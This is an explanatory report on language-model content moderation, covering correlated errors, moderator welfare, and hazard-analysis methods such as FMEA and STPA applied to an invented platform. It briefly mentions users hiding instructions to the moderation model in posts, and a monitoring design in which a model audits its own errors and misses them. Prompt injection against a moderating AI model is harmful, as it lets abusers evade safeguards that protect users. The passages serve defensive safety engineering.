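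To see what changes when platforms share errors, suppose three platforms each flag 1.5% of permitted posts, roughly Gemini's rate on Bluesky, and people publish the same million permitted posts on all three.

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms across the three platforms | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Posts that all three platforms flag | about 3 | 15,000 |

In this example, sharing a model concentrates false alarms on the same posts without increasing the total. If the three platforms make identical errors, 15,000 posts can't be published on any of them, whereas almost every author could still publish somewhere if the errors were independent.

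Real platforms would fall between the two columns. Fasching and Lelkes found large disagreements among seven moderation systems, and even a single model's errors change with the prompt and the threshold. But Zhang and colleagues found that models often gave the same verdict under two different rules, which suggests that a model's tendencies can persist when the prompt changes. Researchers would need to send the same posts through several platforms' full moderation systems to measure the overlap.

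The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) suggests that applications built on many major models could inadvertently spread some governments' restrictions on political criticism. But it concerns models that refuse to engage in such criticism, not models that judge users' posts. Wisniak told Hendrix that some harms in the human-rights analysis were "envisioned" and then discussed with engineers and others. The analysis recommends that platforms use several models, which would help only if those models have different weaknesses.

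### Moderators

Language models can spare people from reading and watching disturbing material. Willner, who has worked in moderation for nearly two decades, describes the job as draining and often dull, with as many as a thousand decisions a day. He says people on Airbnb's outsourced safety teams stayed about nine months on average. He compares better pay and counselling to a better radiation suit for work that a machine could do. He also finds it perverse to recruit members of targeted groups to read the abuse against them on the grounds that they understand its context.

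The reviewers who remain may each see disturbing material more often than before. WYSU (2025), an American public radio station, reported Meta's statement that screening out harmless posts lets reviewers concentrate on content more likely to break its rules. Suppose 100 reviewers each see 1,000 posts a day, of which 100 break the rules. If a model removes permitted posts until half of those left in the queue break the rules, 20 reviewers can handle the rest. Together they see the same 10,000 violating posts, but each sees 500 instead of 100. A model reduces the total exposure only if it also takes over decisions about violating posts.

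Automated moderation also shifts some of the exposure to disturbing content onto people who label training data. Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* cites a 2023 Time magazine investigation into a Kenyan outsourcing firm that worked for OpenAI. The firm's workers labelled tens of thousands of items, some describing child abuse, murder and torture. Labelling a training set could still expose fewer people than reviewing every post, but the low-paid workers who do it may get little of the benefit.

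Moderators also lose work. Meta plans to rely less on the firms that supply it with moderators, which Bloomberg Law says have included Accenture. The Decoder reports that the Financial Times expects the change to save Meta billions a year, though Meta disputes that cost is the reason. Willner accepts that outsourcing firms will cut jobs but expects new jobs overseeing the models. Wisniak doubts that the technology is meant to help moderators at all, and argues that a platform concerned about their welfare would hire more of them and pay them better. Neither gives figures on moderators' health or employment before and after a platform adopted language models.

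### The case for benefit

Willner makes a strong case for language models because he compares them with moderation as it is now, which he thinks people do badly. After working at Facebook, he led trust and safety at OpenAI and then co-founded Zentropi, which develops AI moderation tools, so he also has a commercial interest in the argument. Wisniak, who previously worked at Twitter, wrote the human-rights analysis for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-liberties organisation.

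| Possible benefit | Willner's case | Wisniak's view | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Staff can edit a rule and test the effect at once | Even an accurate system makes many errors at large scale | Models are much faster than people, but testing a new prompt takes time |
| Consistency | One stable set of biases is easier to study than those of a changing workforce | A model can repeat one bias across many platforms | Mixed, since decisions can change with wording and model version |
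| Reasons | A model can record a reason for every decision | Notices and appeals are among the best uses, but explanations can be wrong | Models can produce convincing reasons with no basis in the policy |
| Languages | Platforms could afford local or regional standards | Better coverage is possible, but large gaps remain | Coverage has grown, while accuracy varies widely |

Speed could matter most to targets of abuse. *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (Willner, 2026) describes a tool that detects requests to undress or sexualise real people in photographs. Willner built it in about an hour, and it worked well on examples from X, although he hadn't tried it on a second dataset. The tool screens requests to an AI system rather than users' posts, but the same method can produce a moderation rule. Willner concludes that platforms that fail to stop such obvious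 abuse are choosing not to.

Willner's evidence on consistency comes mainly from experience. At Facebook, he says, 12 employees with a year's practice agreed only about 40% of the time on whether to report material as child sexual abuse. Within a week or two of OpenAI staff first trying GPT-4 on moderation, its decisions matched his more than 90% of the time.

The two figures may not be comparable. Willner doesn't define agreement, but if it means that all 12 employees gave the same answer, each employee could have been quite reliable. Twelve people who are each independently right 93% of the time would be unanimous on only about 42% of cases. Matching one expert on 90% of decisions would then be no improvement on a typical employee. The anecdote is better evidence that large groups of reviewers decide inconsistently than that any one reviewer is worse than a model.

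Willner thinks a written reason is useful even if it doesn't reflect any real reasoning, because staff can use it to find faults in the policy text and check whether an edit fixes them. That standard is reasonable for debugging, but a user who has lost an account needs the real reason to appeal. Meta's notice to Hanson didn't even identify a post, so a platform can have tools that write explanations and still not give users useful ones.

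A model that is better at interpreting language can also both help and harm the same people. Wisniak cites research in which GPT-4o, given some context, decoded up to 98.5% of terms that users had altered to get past moderation, such as "unalive" for "suicide". This ability would help a platform catch coded abuse. But activists and marginalised users also alter words to keep permitted posts from being removed, and a model that decodes those words could remove the posts.

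Willner and Wisniak reach different conclusions, but both expect errors and biases, and both see promise in explanations and in letting users set their own filters. Wisniak mentions CoPE, the small open model behind Zentropi, as a possible way to reduce dependence on a few large companies. Willner reports that CoPE matches GPT-4o at about 1% of the size, but he acknowledges that its performance across languages is hard to test and that it may not suit highly subjective rules.

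Willner and Wisniak disagree most about automatic removal. Willner asks whether a model does better than the human moderators and software that platforms use now, while Wisniak asks whether each restriction is necessary, proportionate and open to an effective remedy. A system could make fewer mistakes than its predecessor and still fail Wisniak's test if the people it wrongly bans lose their data permanently without a proper hearing. Platforms could reduce that harm and keep the speed of automation, for example by suspending an account first and letting its owner download photos and contacts while a person reviews the appeal.

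## What does a hazard analysis examine that an accuracy test does not?

An accuracy test compares a system's decisions with the right answers and counts the differences. A hazard analysis systematically looks for conditions in the system that could lead to harm, before any harm occurs. Those conditions include delays, missing information and mismatched rules, so a hazard analysis can find a danger even when every decision the system makes is correct.

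### Harm when every part works

Suppose a platform bans false information about voting. When the model can't determine whether a post about voting is true, the system hides the post and sends it to a human reviewer, who has 48 hours to decide. On the evening before an election, a local official posts that a polling station has moved from a school to a library. The model can't determine whether this is true, so the system hides the post. Thirty hours later, a reviewer confirms the claim and restores the post. By then the polls have closed, and some voters have gone to the school and given up.

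The model was right to treat the case as doubtful, and the reviewer reached the correct decision by the deadline. An accuracy test would record a success, but people lost their chance to vote because a rule about hiding posts and a 48-hour target were incompatible just before an election.

In the early 2000s, the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed a theory of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as an emergent property, which means that safety depends on how people, technology and their surroundings interact. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) contrasts STAMP with older approaches, which treat an accident as a chain of events that begins with a broken part or a human error. Those approaches worked less well as systems grew more complex and engineers added software to them. In Leveson's sense, only the whole moderation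 system can be safe, even if the model is accurate by itself.

### FMEA: how could each part fail?

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) belongs to the older tradition. Engineers have applied it to the space shuttle and to American nuclear power plants. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe the procedure:

1. List what each part of the system has to do, or the steps of a process.
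2. List the ways in which each part or step could go wrong. These are the failure modes.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score how likely it is to occur, from 1 to 10.
5. Work out how anyone would notice the failure and score detection from 1 to 10.
6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number.
7. Choose remedies, starting with the failures that have the highest numbers.

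risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A high detection score means that the failure is *hard* to notice. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) defines the scale this way. The 2022 paper reverses it, presumably by mistake, since the failures that are easiest to notice would then get the highest priority.

Here are three invented entries for the platform in the election example.

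| Failure | Effect | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model passes a false claim that officials have postponed the vote | People miss the election | The prompt contains no election dates | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| The model flags a joke about a candidate | The author loses a post | The model misreads irony | 4 | 7 | 3 | 84 |
| A removal notice names the wrong rule | The user's appeal addresses the wrong point | The model writes a plausible but false reason | 4 | 6 | 9 | 216 |

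The joke gets a low detection score because its author will probably complain. Few users could tell that a notice named the wrong rule, so this failure gets a 9.

The false claim and the faulty notice have the same risk priority number, although the false claim can stop people from voting and the faulty notice spoils an appeal. This happens because the scores are ranks, and multiplying ranks treats them as quantities. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 4, but there is no reason to think it is 2.25 times as bad. Similarly, if an occurrence score of 3 stands for one post in 100,000 and a score of 6 for one in 1,000, a failure scored 6 is a hundred times as common, but the formula counts it as twice as common.

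Small disagreements about ratings can also reorder the list. If the team raised the severity of the faulty notice from 4 to 5, its number would rise to 270 and it would move ahead of the false claim about the election. Dealing with the most severe failures first, regardless of the product of their ratings, is a sensible precaution. A platform that has measured error rates and can agree on how bad each outcome is can multiply those quantities instead, as Hu's formula for weighing false alarms against misses does.

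### STPA: how could the system lose control?

Leveson and John Thomas developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) from the STAMP theory. An STPA team starts with the harm it wants to prevent and works backwards. The method has four steps, which analysts repeat as the system changes.

The team begins by naming losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders will not accept, and hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. In the election example, the loss is that people miss their chance to vote. Two hazards could lead to it:

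- **H1:** Voters see false instructions about how, when or where to vote.
- **H2:** Voters can't see accurate instructions while they still need them.

The team then turns each hazard into a constraint. For H2, the constraint might be that the system must not keep accurate voting information hidden while people can still act on it. The team also draws a boundary around what the platform can control, which includes the order of the review queue but not the official's decision to move a polling station.

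Next, the team diagrams who or what controls what. A controller can be a person, a group or a program. It sends control actions to whatever it controls and receives feedback. Here, managers set the 48-hour target for reviewers and receive a report of average review times. Software hides posts when the model is unsure, and reviewers restore or remove them. Each controller acts on a process model, its picture of the situation, which may be wrong or out of date.

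The team then takes each control action and looks for ways in which it could lead to a hazard. STPA has four types of unsafe control action. For the action "hide the post", they could be:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software leaves up a false claim that officials have postponed the vote | H1 |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The software hides a true notice about a polling station on the eve of the election | H2 |
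| Badly timed | The software hides a false claim only after most voters have seen it | H1 |
| Wrongly prolonged or cut short | The software keeps the true notice hidden until the polls have closed | H2 |

Finally, the team writes loss scenarios, which explain why each of these would happen. The true notice might stay hidden because the queue sorts posts by time of arrival and shows no deadlines, so reviewers believe nothing in it is urgent. Managers might not notice because they see only the average review time, which is well below 48 hours. The team also considers why a correct action might have no effect. For example, a reviewer might restore the post, but a software fault keeps it out of people's feeds. Each scenario leads to a safety requirement, such as putting posts about voting at the front of the queue before an election.

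### What each method tends to overlook

| | Accuracy test | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Posts with known answers | Parts or steps | Losses |
| Result | Error rates | Failures in order of priority | Unsafe control actions, their causes and safety requirements |
| Main strength | Measures how often decisions are wrong | Covers each part in detail | Finds bad timing, missing feedback and poor coordination |
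| Common blind spot | Harm from correct decisions | Harm that occurs when no part has failed | How likely each scenario is |

A careful FMEA team could also have found the problem with the polling station if it had listed "review urgent posts in time" as a step. But the platform's target was 48 hours, so a review after 30 hours would not look like a failure. Analysts are more likely to find the problem with STPA because it requires them to consider the timing and duration of every action.

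STPA produces a long list of problems but doesn't estimate how likely they are. A platform still needs error rates to decide which to address first, so hazard analysis can't replace accuracy tests.

Both methods also assume that the system's purpose is acceptable. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. An analysis might make the software slightly safer, but it wouldn't address the objection that nobody should automate that judgement.

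### Trials on machine learning

Researchers have explored these methods for machine learning in at least four studies since 2022. None of the four tested a live moderation system or followed a product after launch to see whether the analysis had prevented harm.

#### Interviews with practitioners

For the 2022 study, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers and only two were engineers. The interviewer explained each method for about five minutes, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique as the example for STPA, and then discussed it for ten minutes.

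Participants said their current work was inconsistent and that they had too little time for it. They generally agreed that STPA and FMEA would both give the work a useful structure. They liked that STPA starts with the people a system could harm, but some warned that a diagram of controllers and feedback would oversimplify social relationships. They found FMEA more familiar but thought it did not adequately cover how people use a system.

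One research scientist pointed out that for many social harms, nobody knows whether the probability is 10% or 90%, which is a serious problem for FMEA's occurrence score. Moderation may be an easier case, because a platform can measure many kinds of error on a sample of past posts. It would still have to guess how often rarer or less direct harms occur, such as a wrongful ban causing someone to lose their business.

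The main obstacle participants saw was company culture. Companies reward product teams for launching features, and a hazard analysis can delay a launch. One product manager described the methods as "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Participants were giving first impressions without training in safety engineering, and they didn't have enough time to give proper feedback on STPA's last step. An earlier eight-participant study that the paper cites was more pessimistic, concluding that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

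#### An image generator for artists

The 2023 study applied both methods to software that generates images from text. Rismani and colleagues gathered information from workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who had worked on such systems, then analysed three stages of development and use.

| Stage | Failure modes found with FMEA | Unsafe control actions found with STPA |
|---|---|---|
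| Filtering the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with safety filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a filmmaker preparing a video for a client | 11 | 9 |

Both totals happen to be 47, but they are a poor way to compare the methods. The lists weren't meant to be complete, and an analyst can always split one problem into two. The same researcher also led all six analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, so ideas from one method could easily have carried over to the other.

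With both methods, the team found that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, including words that particular social groups use. Only the STPA analysis covered how teams work together. It identified the risk that the team responsible for ethical requirements would deliver them too late for the product team to build the necessary filters. It also found a missing feedback loop, because the product team didn't see the results of the filter that checked finished pictures. An accuracy test of the image model would not have found either problem.

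The safety-filter stage is the closest to content moderation, since the filters check written requests and pictures for adult content. The FMEA listed failures such as a filter that fails on Arabic written in Latin letters and one that rejects innocent requests because their words often appear alongside harmful material. Tests of moderation models have found similar weaknesses, such as poor accuracy on Hindi in Latin letters. This overlap suggests that a team can anticipate some realistic errors before it has any test results. But the study had no independent list of real failures to compare with its findings, so it can't show how many the analysts missed.

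#### PHASE

*From Silos to Systems* adapts STPA for AI under the name PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). Rismani and colleagues developed it through three case studies: a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a program that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes, and an image generator. They changed each step of the method:

- Losses include social harms, such as a loss of privacy or diversity, along with injuries and poor performance.
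- An AI system can change roles in the control diagram. A warning model only informs a doctor who is free to ignore it, but it partly controls a doctor whose hospital requires staff to follow it.
- Unsafe control actions include poor design choices and failures of communication between teams, as well as malfunctions.
- Loss scenarios include changes in what a model can do after an update, after retraining or when people find new uses for it.

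The sepsis case shows why the change of roles matters. Even if an audit found the warning model acceptably accurate and fair, a baby could still die because a doctor misunderstood an alert or trusted it too much. A similar problem can arise in moderation, where a reviewer is supposed to control the model's decisions. If reviewers routinely follow its wrong suggestions, as many participants did in the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, a diagram that shows them in control is misleading.

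Rismani and colleagues describe changing capabilities as a kind of loss scenario unique to AI, which seems too strong because updates change ordinary software too. But the effects of updating a language model are harder to predict from a description of the update. The unexplained shift in GPT-3.5's errors in 2023 is an example.

The results of a PHASE analysis depend on who carries it out. Analysts choose which losses count and where to draw the boundary, and they can leave out social factors altogether. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and comparing their lists. Rismani and colleagues piloted the guidelines with graduate students but didn't measure whether PHASE finds more hazards than ordinary STPA.

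#### Using a language model to do the analysis

Hazard analysis takes time and expertise that many software teams lack. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) propose using a language model for much of the routine work in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*. They used GPT-4o to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails.

The team identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50 with the model's help. Analysing all the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The researchers say they would not otherwise have thought of some of the hazards, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas.

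The numbers are large partly because the researchers defined loss very broadly, including "lack of personalization". They designed controls for only three of the 50 hazards and, in the later steps, examined one control action in detail. That analysis showed that nothing in their design ensured anyone would regularly check the dashboard they had added for monitoring the app, or keep responding after too many false alerts.

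Hong and colleagues warn that developers may rely too heavily on the model and produce a shallow analysis. If the same model also moderates the platform's posts, its list of hazards may omit its own weaknesses. The study shows that a language model can produce many ideas with little effort, but it doesn't show how many important hazards the model leaves out, because it didn't compare the results with an analysis by safety experts.

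### Individual rulings or a whole system?

Legal scholars have had a similar argument. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) rejects the idea that a platform works like a court, applying rules to one post after another and correcting its mistakes on appeal. Douek calls moderation "mass speech administration" and argues that giving users ever more rights to individual review produces "accountability theater". Douek thinks regulators should concentrate on decisions that platforms make before any case arises, such as how to design their systems and which errors to accept. The proposals include annual moderation plans, compliance reports and audits.

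The number of decisions supports part of this argument. Facebook took down 914.5 million pieces of content in one three-month period (Husovec, 2024, *Principles of the Digital Services Act*). Spending five minutes on each would require about 150,000 full-time reviewers. But a right to appeal requires review only when someone complains. If users appealed 1% of the removals, about 1,500 reviewers could handle the appeals, which a company of that size could afford.

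Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, agrees that moderation is a complex system but says scholars had already described it that way. Klonick objects to presenting individual rights and systemic reform as alternatives, because individual decisions are part of the system and users have only recently won some procedural protection. Audits and compliance reports could also become just for show if companies learn to perform well for the auditor. Klonick especially worries about Douek's proposal that a government agency enforce the reforms, since an agency with a vague mandate to improve "quality" could come to control speech.

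*Content Moderation by AI Systems* (Fischman-Afori, 2024) argues more directly for individual rights. It argues that people affected by a decision should get reasons they can understand, a chance to be heard, and a case-by-case review by a human with real discretion. It contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which resembles product liability law and doesn't directly address individual rights. Hazard analysis is open to the same criticism, because a platform could use it to reduce total harm and still give a wrongly banned person no way to object.

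Appeals also limit a company's power. As Husovec explains, the Digital Services Act lets platforms keep writing most of their own rules for legal content but takes away their monopoly on interpreting them. This would be a reason to allow appeals even if they corrected only a small share of errors.

The election example shows why a platform needs both approaches. An appeal by the local official would probably have come too late to help voters, whereas reviewers working from a better-ordered queue could have restored the post in time. But reordering the queue does not help a person whose account the platform has already banned by mistake. In STPA's terms, an appeal can also serve as feedback if the platform records why the original decision was wrong and tells the staff who write the prompts and set the review targets.

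## How would one carry out a hazard analysis of a moderation system?

There seems to be no published STPA of a content moderation system, so the example that follows is only an illustration. It describes an imaginary platform called Lantern, and all the numbers are invented.

Lantern's users write 2 million posts a day. A router passes 100,000 of them to a general language model, which Lantern rents from a supplier. Lantern puts its rules in the model's prompt, and the model returns a label, a severity and a score for each post. Enforcement software then removes the clear violations and sends doubtful cases to 25 reviewers, who together can handle 20,000 cases a day. If the model rates a post "severe", as it should for child sexual exploitation, the software immediately disables the user's account.

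### Existing maps of moderation systems

A team at Lantern could start from published descriptions of how platforms work. DRCF, a forum of British regulators, hosts a set of diagrams organised by a framework called ASPARC. They follow users and their posts through five phases, from signing on to the platform's audits and transparency reports. The diagrams date from the COVID-19 pandemic and describe older classifiers, but many of the connections they show would still matter at Lantern:

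- Reviewers' decisions become training data.
- Removed posts go into a "content bank", which blocks new copies.
- Reported posts usually stay visible until the platform has assessed them.
- A user's record, including past appeals, can make later reports more or less credible.

One error can cause others through these connections. If a reviewer restores a wrongly removed photograph but nobody takes it out of the content bank, the software will keep blocking new copies.

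In *Umpires of Social Media*, Zaitsev (2025) used systems theory to study how the pandemic disrupted moderation at Facebook, and found conflicting goals among stakeholders, breakdowns in communication, and problems with both human and algorithmic moderators. An STPA team would look for the same conflicts before a disruption like the pandemic exposed them.

A real team would also interview the people who run the system, because diagrams rarely show how staff work around a slow queue or an unclear rule. For a 2023 STPA of American laboratory data, researchers interviewed fifty stakeholders and identified hundreds of unsafe actions and scenarios, according to MIT's list of STPA studies.

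### Losses and hazards

Klein (2025), an engineer at Google, advises analysts to leave out causes and low-level details when they define losses. For example, they would write "injury" rather than "injury because the model missed a threat", since naming one cause could stop the team from looking for others. Lantern's team names five losses.

| Loss | Example |
|---|---|
| L1: People suffer injury, death or serious distress | A stalker acts on a threat that stayed up |
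| L2: People lose their livelihood, reputation or personal records | A wrongful ban closes a baker's only sales page |
| L3: People lose the chance to speak or to learn something in time | Lantern hides a true flood warning |
| L4: A group loses the ability to take part on equal terms | Abuse in one language stays up, and its speakers leave |
| L5: Lantern loses money or public trust | A regulator fines the company |

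The list depends on whom the team counts as a stakeholder. Northeastern University's *Stakeholders and Values* includes victims of sexual violence, whose abusers may post private images of them, and young children who join despite a ban. A team that considered only legitimate account holders could overlook both groups. The team can also check its list against the Digital Services Act's categories of systemic risk, which, according to *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), include illegal content, harm to elections, and harm to public health and minors.

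The team then identifies four hazards.

| Hazard | Losses |
|---|---|
| H1: Content that endangers someone remains available | L1, L4, L5 |
| H2: Permitted content or accounts remain blocked | L2, L3, L4, L5 |
| H3: A user can permanently lose an account or its data before a person has reviewed the case | L2, L5 |
| H4: Reviewers see more disturbing material than they can safely handle | L1 |

A threat can stay up for an hour without anyone acting on it, and Klein points out that such hazards give the people in charge time to respond. A faulty audit is not on the list because it is a possible cause of H1, and the team looks for causes in the last step.

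### Who controls what?

| Controller | Actions going down | Feedback coming up |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Demands reports from management, investigates, imposes fines | Yearly reports, complaints from users |
| Management | Sets budgets, deadlines and targets for the policy team and reviewers | Weekly counts of removals, bans and successful appeals |
| Policy team | Writes the prompt, sets thresholds, chooses the model version | Test scores, weekly counts, reviewers' comments |
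| Language model | Sends labels, severities and scores to the enforcement software | None |
| Reviewers | Confirm or reverse the software's decisions | The post, the model's verdict, the user's appeal |
| Enforcement software | Removes and restores posts, disables accounts, escalates cases, sends notices | Reports, appeals, reviewers' decisions |
| Users | None over the system, although they decide what to post | They send reports and appeals upwards |

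The right-hand column shows several weaknesses. Management sees what the system did but not what it missed. The model receives no information about reversed decisions, so it will repeat a mistake until someone changes the prompt or the model. The policy team works from the prompt, while reviewers work from their own guidelines, and the two texts can become inconsistent over time.

The supplier is not in the table because it lies outside the boundary of the analysis. Lantern's staff can't control how the supplier trains its model, but they can choose which version to use and how to test it.

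### Unsafe control actions

A complete description of an unsafe control action has five parts: who acts, what the action is, how it goes wrong, under what conditions, and which hazard follows. For example, "the enforcement software (who) disables an account (action) wrongly (type) when hackers have posted from it (conditions), which leads to H2 (hazard)".

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) counts doing things in the wrong order as a type of bad timing. This matters for bans, because deleting an account's data may be acceptable after an appeal but not before it.

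| Action | Not given | Wrongly given | Badly timed or out of order | Stopped too soon or kept too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Remove a post** | The software leaves up a post that gives a woman's address and urges people to "visit" her (H1) | The software removes a survivor's account of abuse (H2) | The software removes a threat only after thousands of people have copied it (H1) | A reviewer restores a photograph, but the content bank keeps blocking new copies (H2) |
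| **Disable an account** | A man who repeatedly threatens his former partner keeps his account (H1) | The software bans someone because of what hackers posted (H2) | The software deletes the account's data before a reviewer decides the appeal (H3) | A suspension expires while its owner is still making threats (H1) |
| **Escalate a case** | The model confidently passes an ambiguous threat, so no reviewer sees it (H1) | The software sends reviewers thousands of gory videos that need no human judgement (H4) | A threat to attack someone tonight joins the end of a two-day queue (H1) | The software closes an unread case after 72 hours (H1) |
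| **Release a new prompt or model version** | The policy team keeps an old prompt after people adopt a new coded threat (H1) | The team releases a prompt that treats family photographs as exploitation (H2) | The new prompt goes live before reviewers receive the matching guidelines, so they judge appeals by the old rule (H2) | Engineers withdraw a faulty prompt from live posts but leave it running elsewhere (H2) |

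Releases are easy to overlook because they don't act on any particular post. But a bad release can affect every post the system checks, while a reviewer's mistake usually affects one user.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool in which a language model follows a written constitution. The hazards it identifies include a constitution that changes between runs, unlogged model calls, and confusion over which model version produced an output. It also describes a tampered input that steers the result. A user on Lantern could try this by hiding instructions to the model in a post.

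### Loss scenario 1: a mass wrongful ban

Newspapers report that predators are collecting family photographs on Lantern. Management asks for a stricter rule by Friday, and the policy team expands the "severe" category from "sexual images of children" to "images of children that could attract sexual interest". The new prompt catches more violations in the test set and raises no false alarms, but the test set contains hardly any ordinary family photographs.

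The team releases the prompt to the whole platform at 6 p.m. on Friday. Lantern also starts checking 600,000 stored photographs of children against the new rule, at 10,000 an hour. The old prompt wrongly labelled 0.02% of permitted family photographs as severe, and the new one wrongly labels 1%. If each photograph belongs to a different account, the scan wrongly disables about 100 accounts an hour.

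In Klein's example of an ordinary software service, an engineer decides whether to return to an earlier version by checking response errors, the release timeline and customers' complaints. Lantern's engineer on duty sees nothing wrong because the servers are responding normally, although many of the answers are wrong. Staff who notice the extra bans think the new rule is working, because it was meant to find more violations.

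At noon on Sunday, after about 4,200 wrongful bans, an engineer sees complaints on another site and rolls back the prompt. The rollback applies only to new posts. The archive scan, which loaded its own copy of the prompt on Friday, runs for another 18 hours and disables 1,800 more accounts.

Of the 6,000 people banned, 3,600 appeal. Only two reviewers are trained for child-safety cases, and together they can decide 160 appeals a day. Lantern deletes a disabled account's data after 14 days, and the reviewers can decide only 2,240 appeals in that time. The other 1,360 people lose their photographs and contacts before their appeals are decided. Those who didn't appeal lose theirs too, unless staff find and restore their accounts in time.

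*Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) provides a checklist of causes, several of which apply here. Staff had a wrong process model because they mistook the extra bans for success. Feedback about wrongful bans came late. The archive scan and the live system followed different versions of the rule. Hong and colleagues found a similar cause when they analysed changes to the prompt or model in their hiking app: staff might trust a new version's improvements without checking how it affected the rest of the system.

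The team turns these causes into requirements. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) recommends making requirements testable, and gives time limits and confirmation steps as examples.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| R1: Before a release, staff run the new prompt on at least 300 permitted posts of each kind that the changed rule could affect | Try to release a prompt without these results and check that the software refuses |
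| R2: After 20 automatic bans in an hour, the software stops banning accounts until a person approves more | Send 100 false "severe" labels to a test copy of the system and count the bans |
| R3: A rollback stops every process that uses the withdrawn prompt within ten minutes and lists the accounts it affected | Roll back a prompt during a trial archive scan and look for later decisions by the old version |
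| R4: The software keeps an account's data until the time for appeals has passed and a person has decided any appeal | Leave a test appeal open beyond the normal deletion date |

R1 would probably have prevented this release. If a prompt wrongly flags 1% of family photographs, the chance that 300 of them reveal at least one error is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

But testing 300 photographs can't show that a prompt is safe. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below the old 0.02%, staff would need to test about 15,000 permitted photographs and get no false alarms. Lantern therefore also needs R2 to limit the damage from errors that testing misses.

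Under R2, the archive scan would have reached the limit after about 12 minutes. A limit that reset every hour would have been much weaker, because it would still have allowed 840 wrongful bans by Sunday noon.

The team then has to analyse the new limit in the same way. During a real wave of abuse, R2 could leave dangerous accounts active, and attackers might trigger it deliberately. Lantern could reduce this risk by hiding the flagged posts and temporarily stopping their authors from posting or messaging. The authors could still sign in, download their data and appeal.

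R4 also corrects a conflict with the Digital Services Act, which gives users at least six months to complain. A successful complaint is of little use if Lantern has already deleted the account's contents. According to DRCF, platforms typically keep deleted content for 30 to 90 days, which would have given the two reviewers time to finish the queue but is still shorter than six months.

### Loss scenario 2: an unseen rise in misses

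Two months later, the supplier updates the language model, and Lantern's system switches to the new version automatically. The prompt stays the same. Users write about 400 threats a day. The old version caught 80% of them, but the new version catches 50% because it mistakes many indirect threats for jokes.

| Per day | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that the system catches | 320 | 200 |
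| Threats that it misses | 80 | 200 |
| Missed threats that users report | 8 | 20 |

Managers see only the first row and conclude that users are making fewer threats. Lantern's audit appears to confirm this. Each day, the same language model labels 5,000 random posts that the system left up, and it finds no threats because it makes the same mistakes. The managers move some reviewers to other work.

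Reports from users could still reveal the problem, but Lantern's software sends them to the model first. A woman reports five messages from a man who writes that he knows when she gets home. The model has already allowed the messages, and it closes all five reports within seconds. The man later attacks her outside her home.

In this scenario, every check on the model depends on the model itself. Having people label the audit sample would remove that dependence but wouldn't be enough to detect the change. Missed threats now make up about one in 10,000 posts, so a random sample of 5,000 would contain 0.5 missed threats on average, compared with 0.2 before the update. Because random samples contain so few, Lantern needs checks that concentrate on threats.

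| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| R5: Lantern uses a new model version only after staff have tested it with the current prompt | Offer the system an untested version and check that it keeps the old one |
| R6: Every day, the system checks 200 threats that people have labelled, and it raises an alarm if it catches at least 20 fewer than usual | Substitute a weaker model in a trial and time the alarm |
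| R7: Each week, people label an audit sample without seeing the model's verdict, with extra posts from threatening conversations and users' reports | Add known threats to the sample and count how many the labellers find |
| R8: A person reads every report of a threat within four hours, even if the model has passed the post | Send test reports at different times, including at night, and measure the delay |

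After the supplier's update, the system would catch about 100 of the test threats under R6, down from about 160, so the alarm would go off within a day. Staff would have to replace some of the test threats regularly, since people change their wording. For R7, staff would need to weight the results as Pinterest does, so that the extra suspicious posts don't make threats look more common than they are.

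If users report 300 posts a day as threats, reading them all, as R8 requires, takes only 1.5% of the reviewers' capacity. Meeting the four-hour limit at night may cost more than the reading itself.

Somebody also has to act on the alarms. An STPA of health software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, included in MIT's list, traced recurring weaknesses partly to unused or delayed feedback and to clinical rules without a clear owner. Lantern could avoid this by making one person responsible for each rule and each alarm.

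Most of these requirements change the system's design rather than add reviewers. Developers don't always choose to change the design. Cramer, Maxam and Davis, in *Engineering Patterns for Trust and Safety on Social Media Platforms*, studied 60 discussions among developers of the social networks Mastodon and Diaspora. Most of the safety problems came from shortcomings in the design, yet the developers preferred to add moderation or ask for users' consent. On average, safety issues took 147 days longer to resolve than other issues.

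### Trying out rules in a simulation

A team can test a limit on bans with false labels, but it can't safely start a wave of abuse to see how its penalties affect real users. A simulation could help. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 10,000 users and five possible responses to a post: nothing, a warning, reduced reach, removal or a permanent ban. It bases the effects of each response on earlier studies. For example, a removal makes the post's author 20% less harmful and 20% less active, on average.

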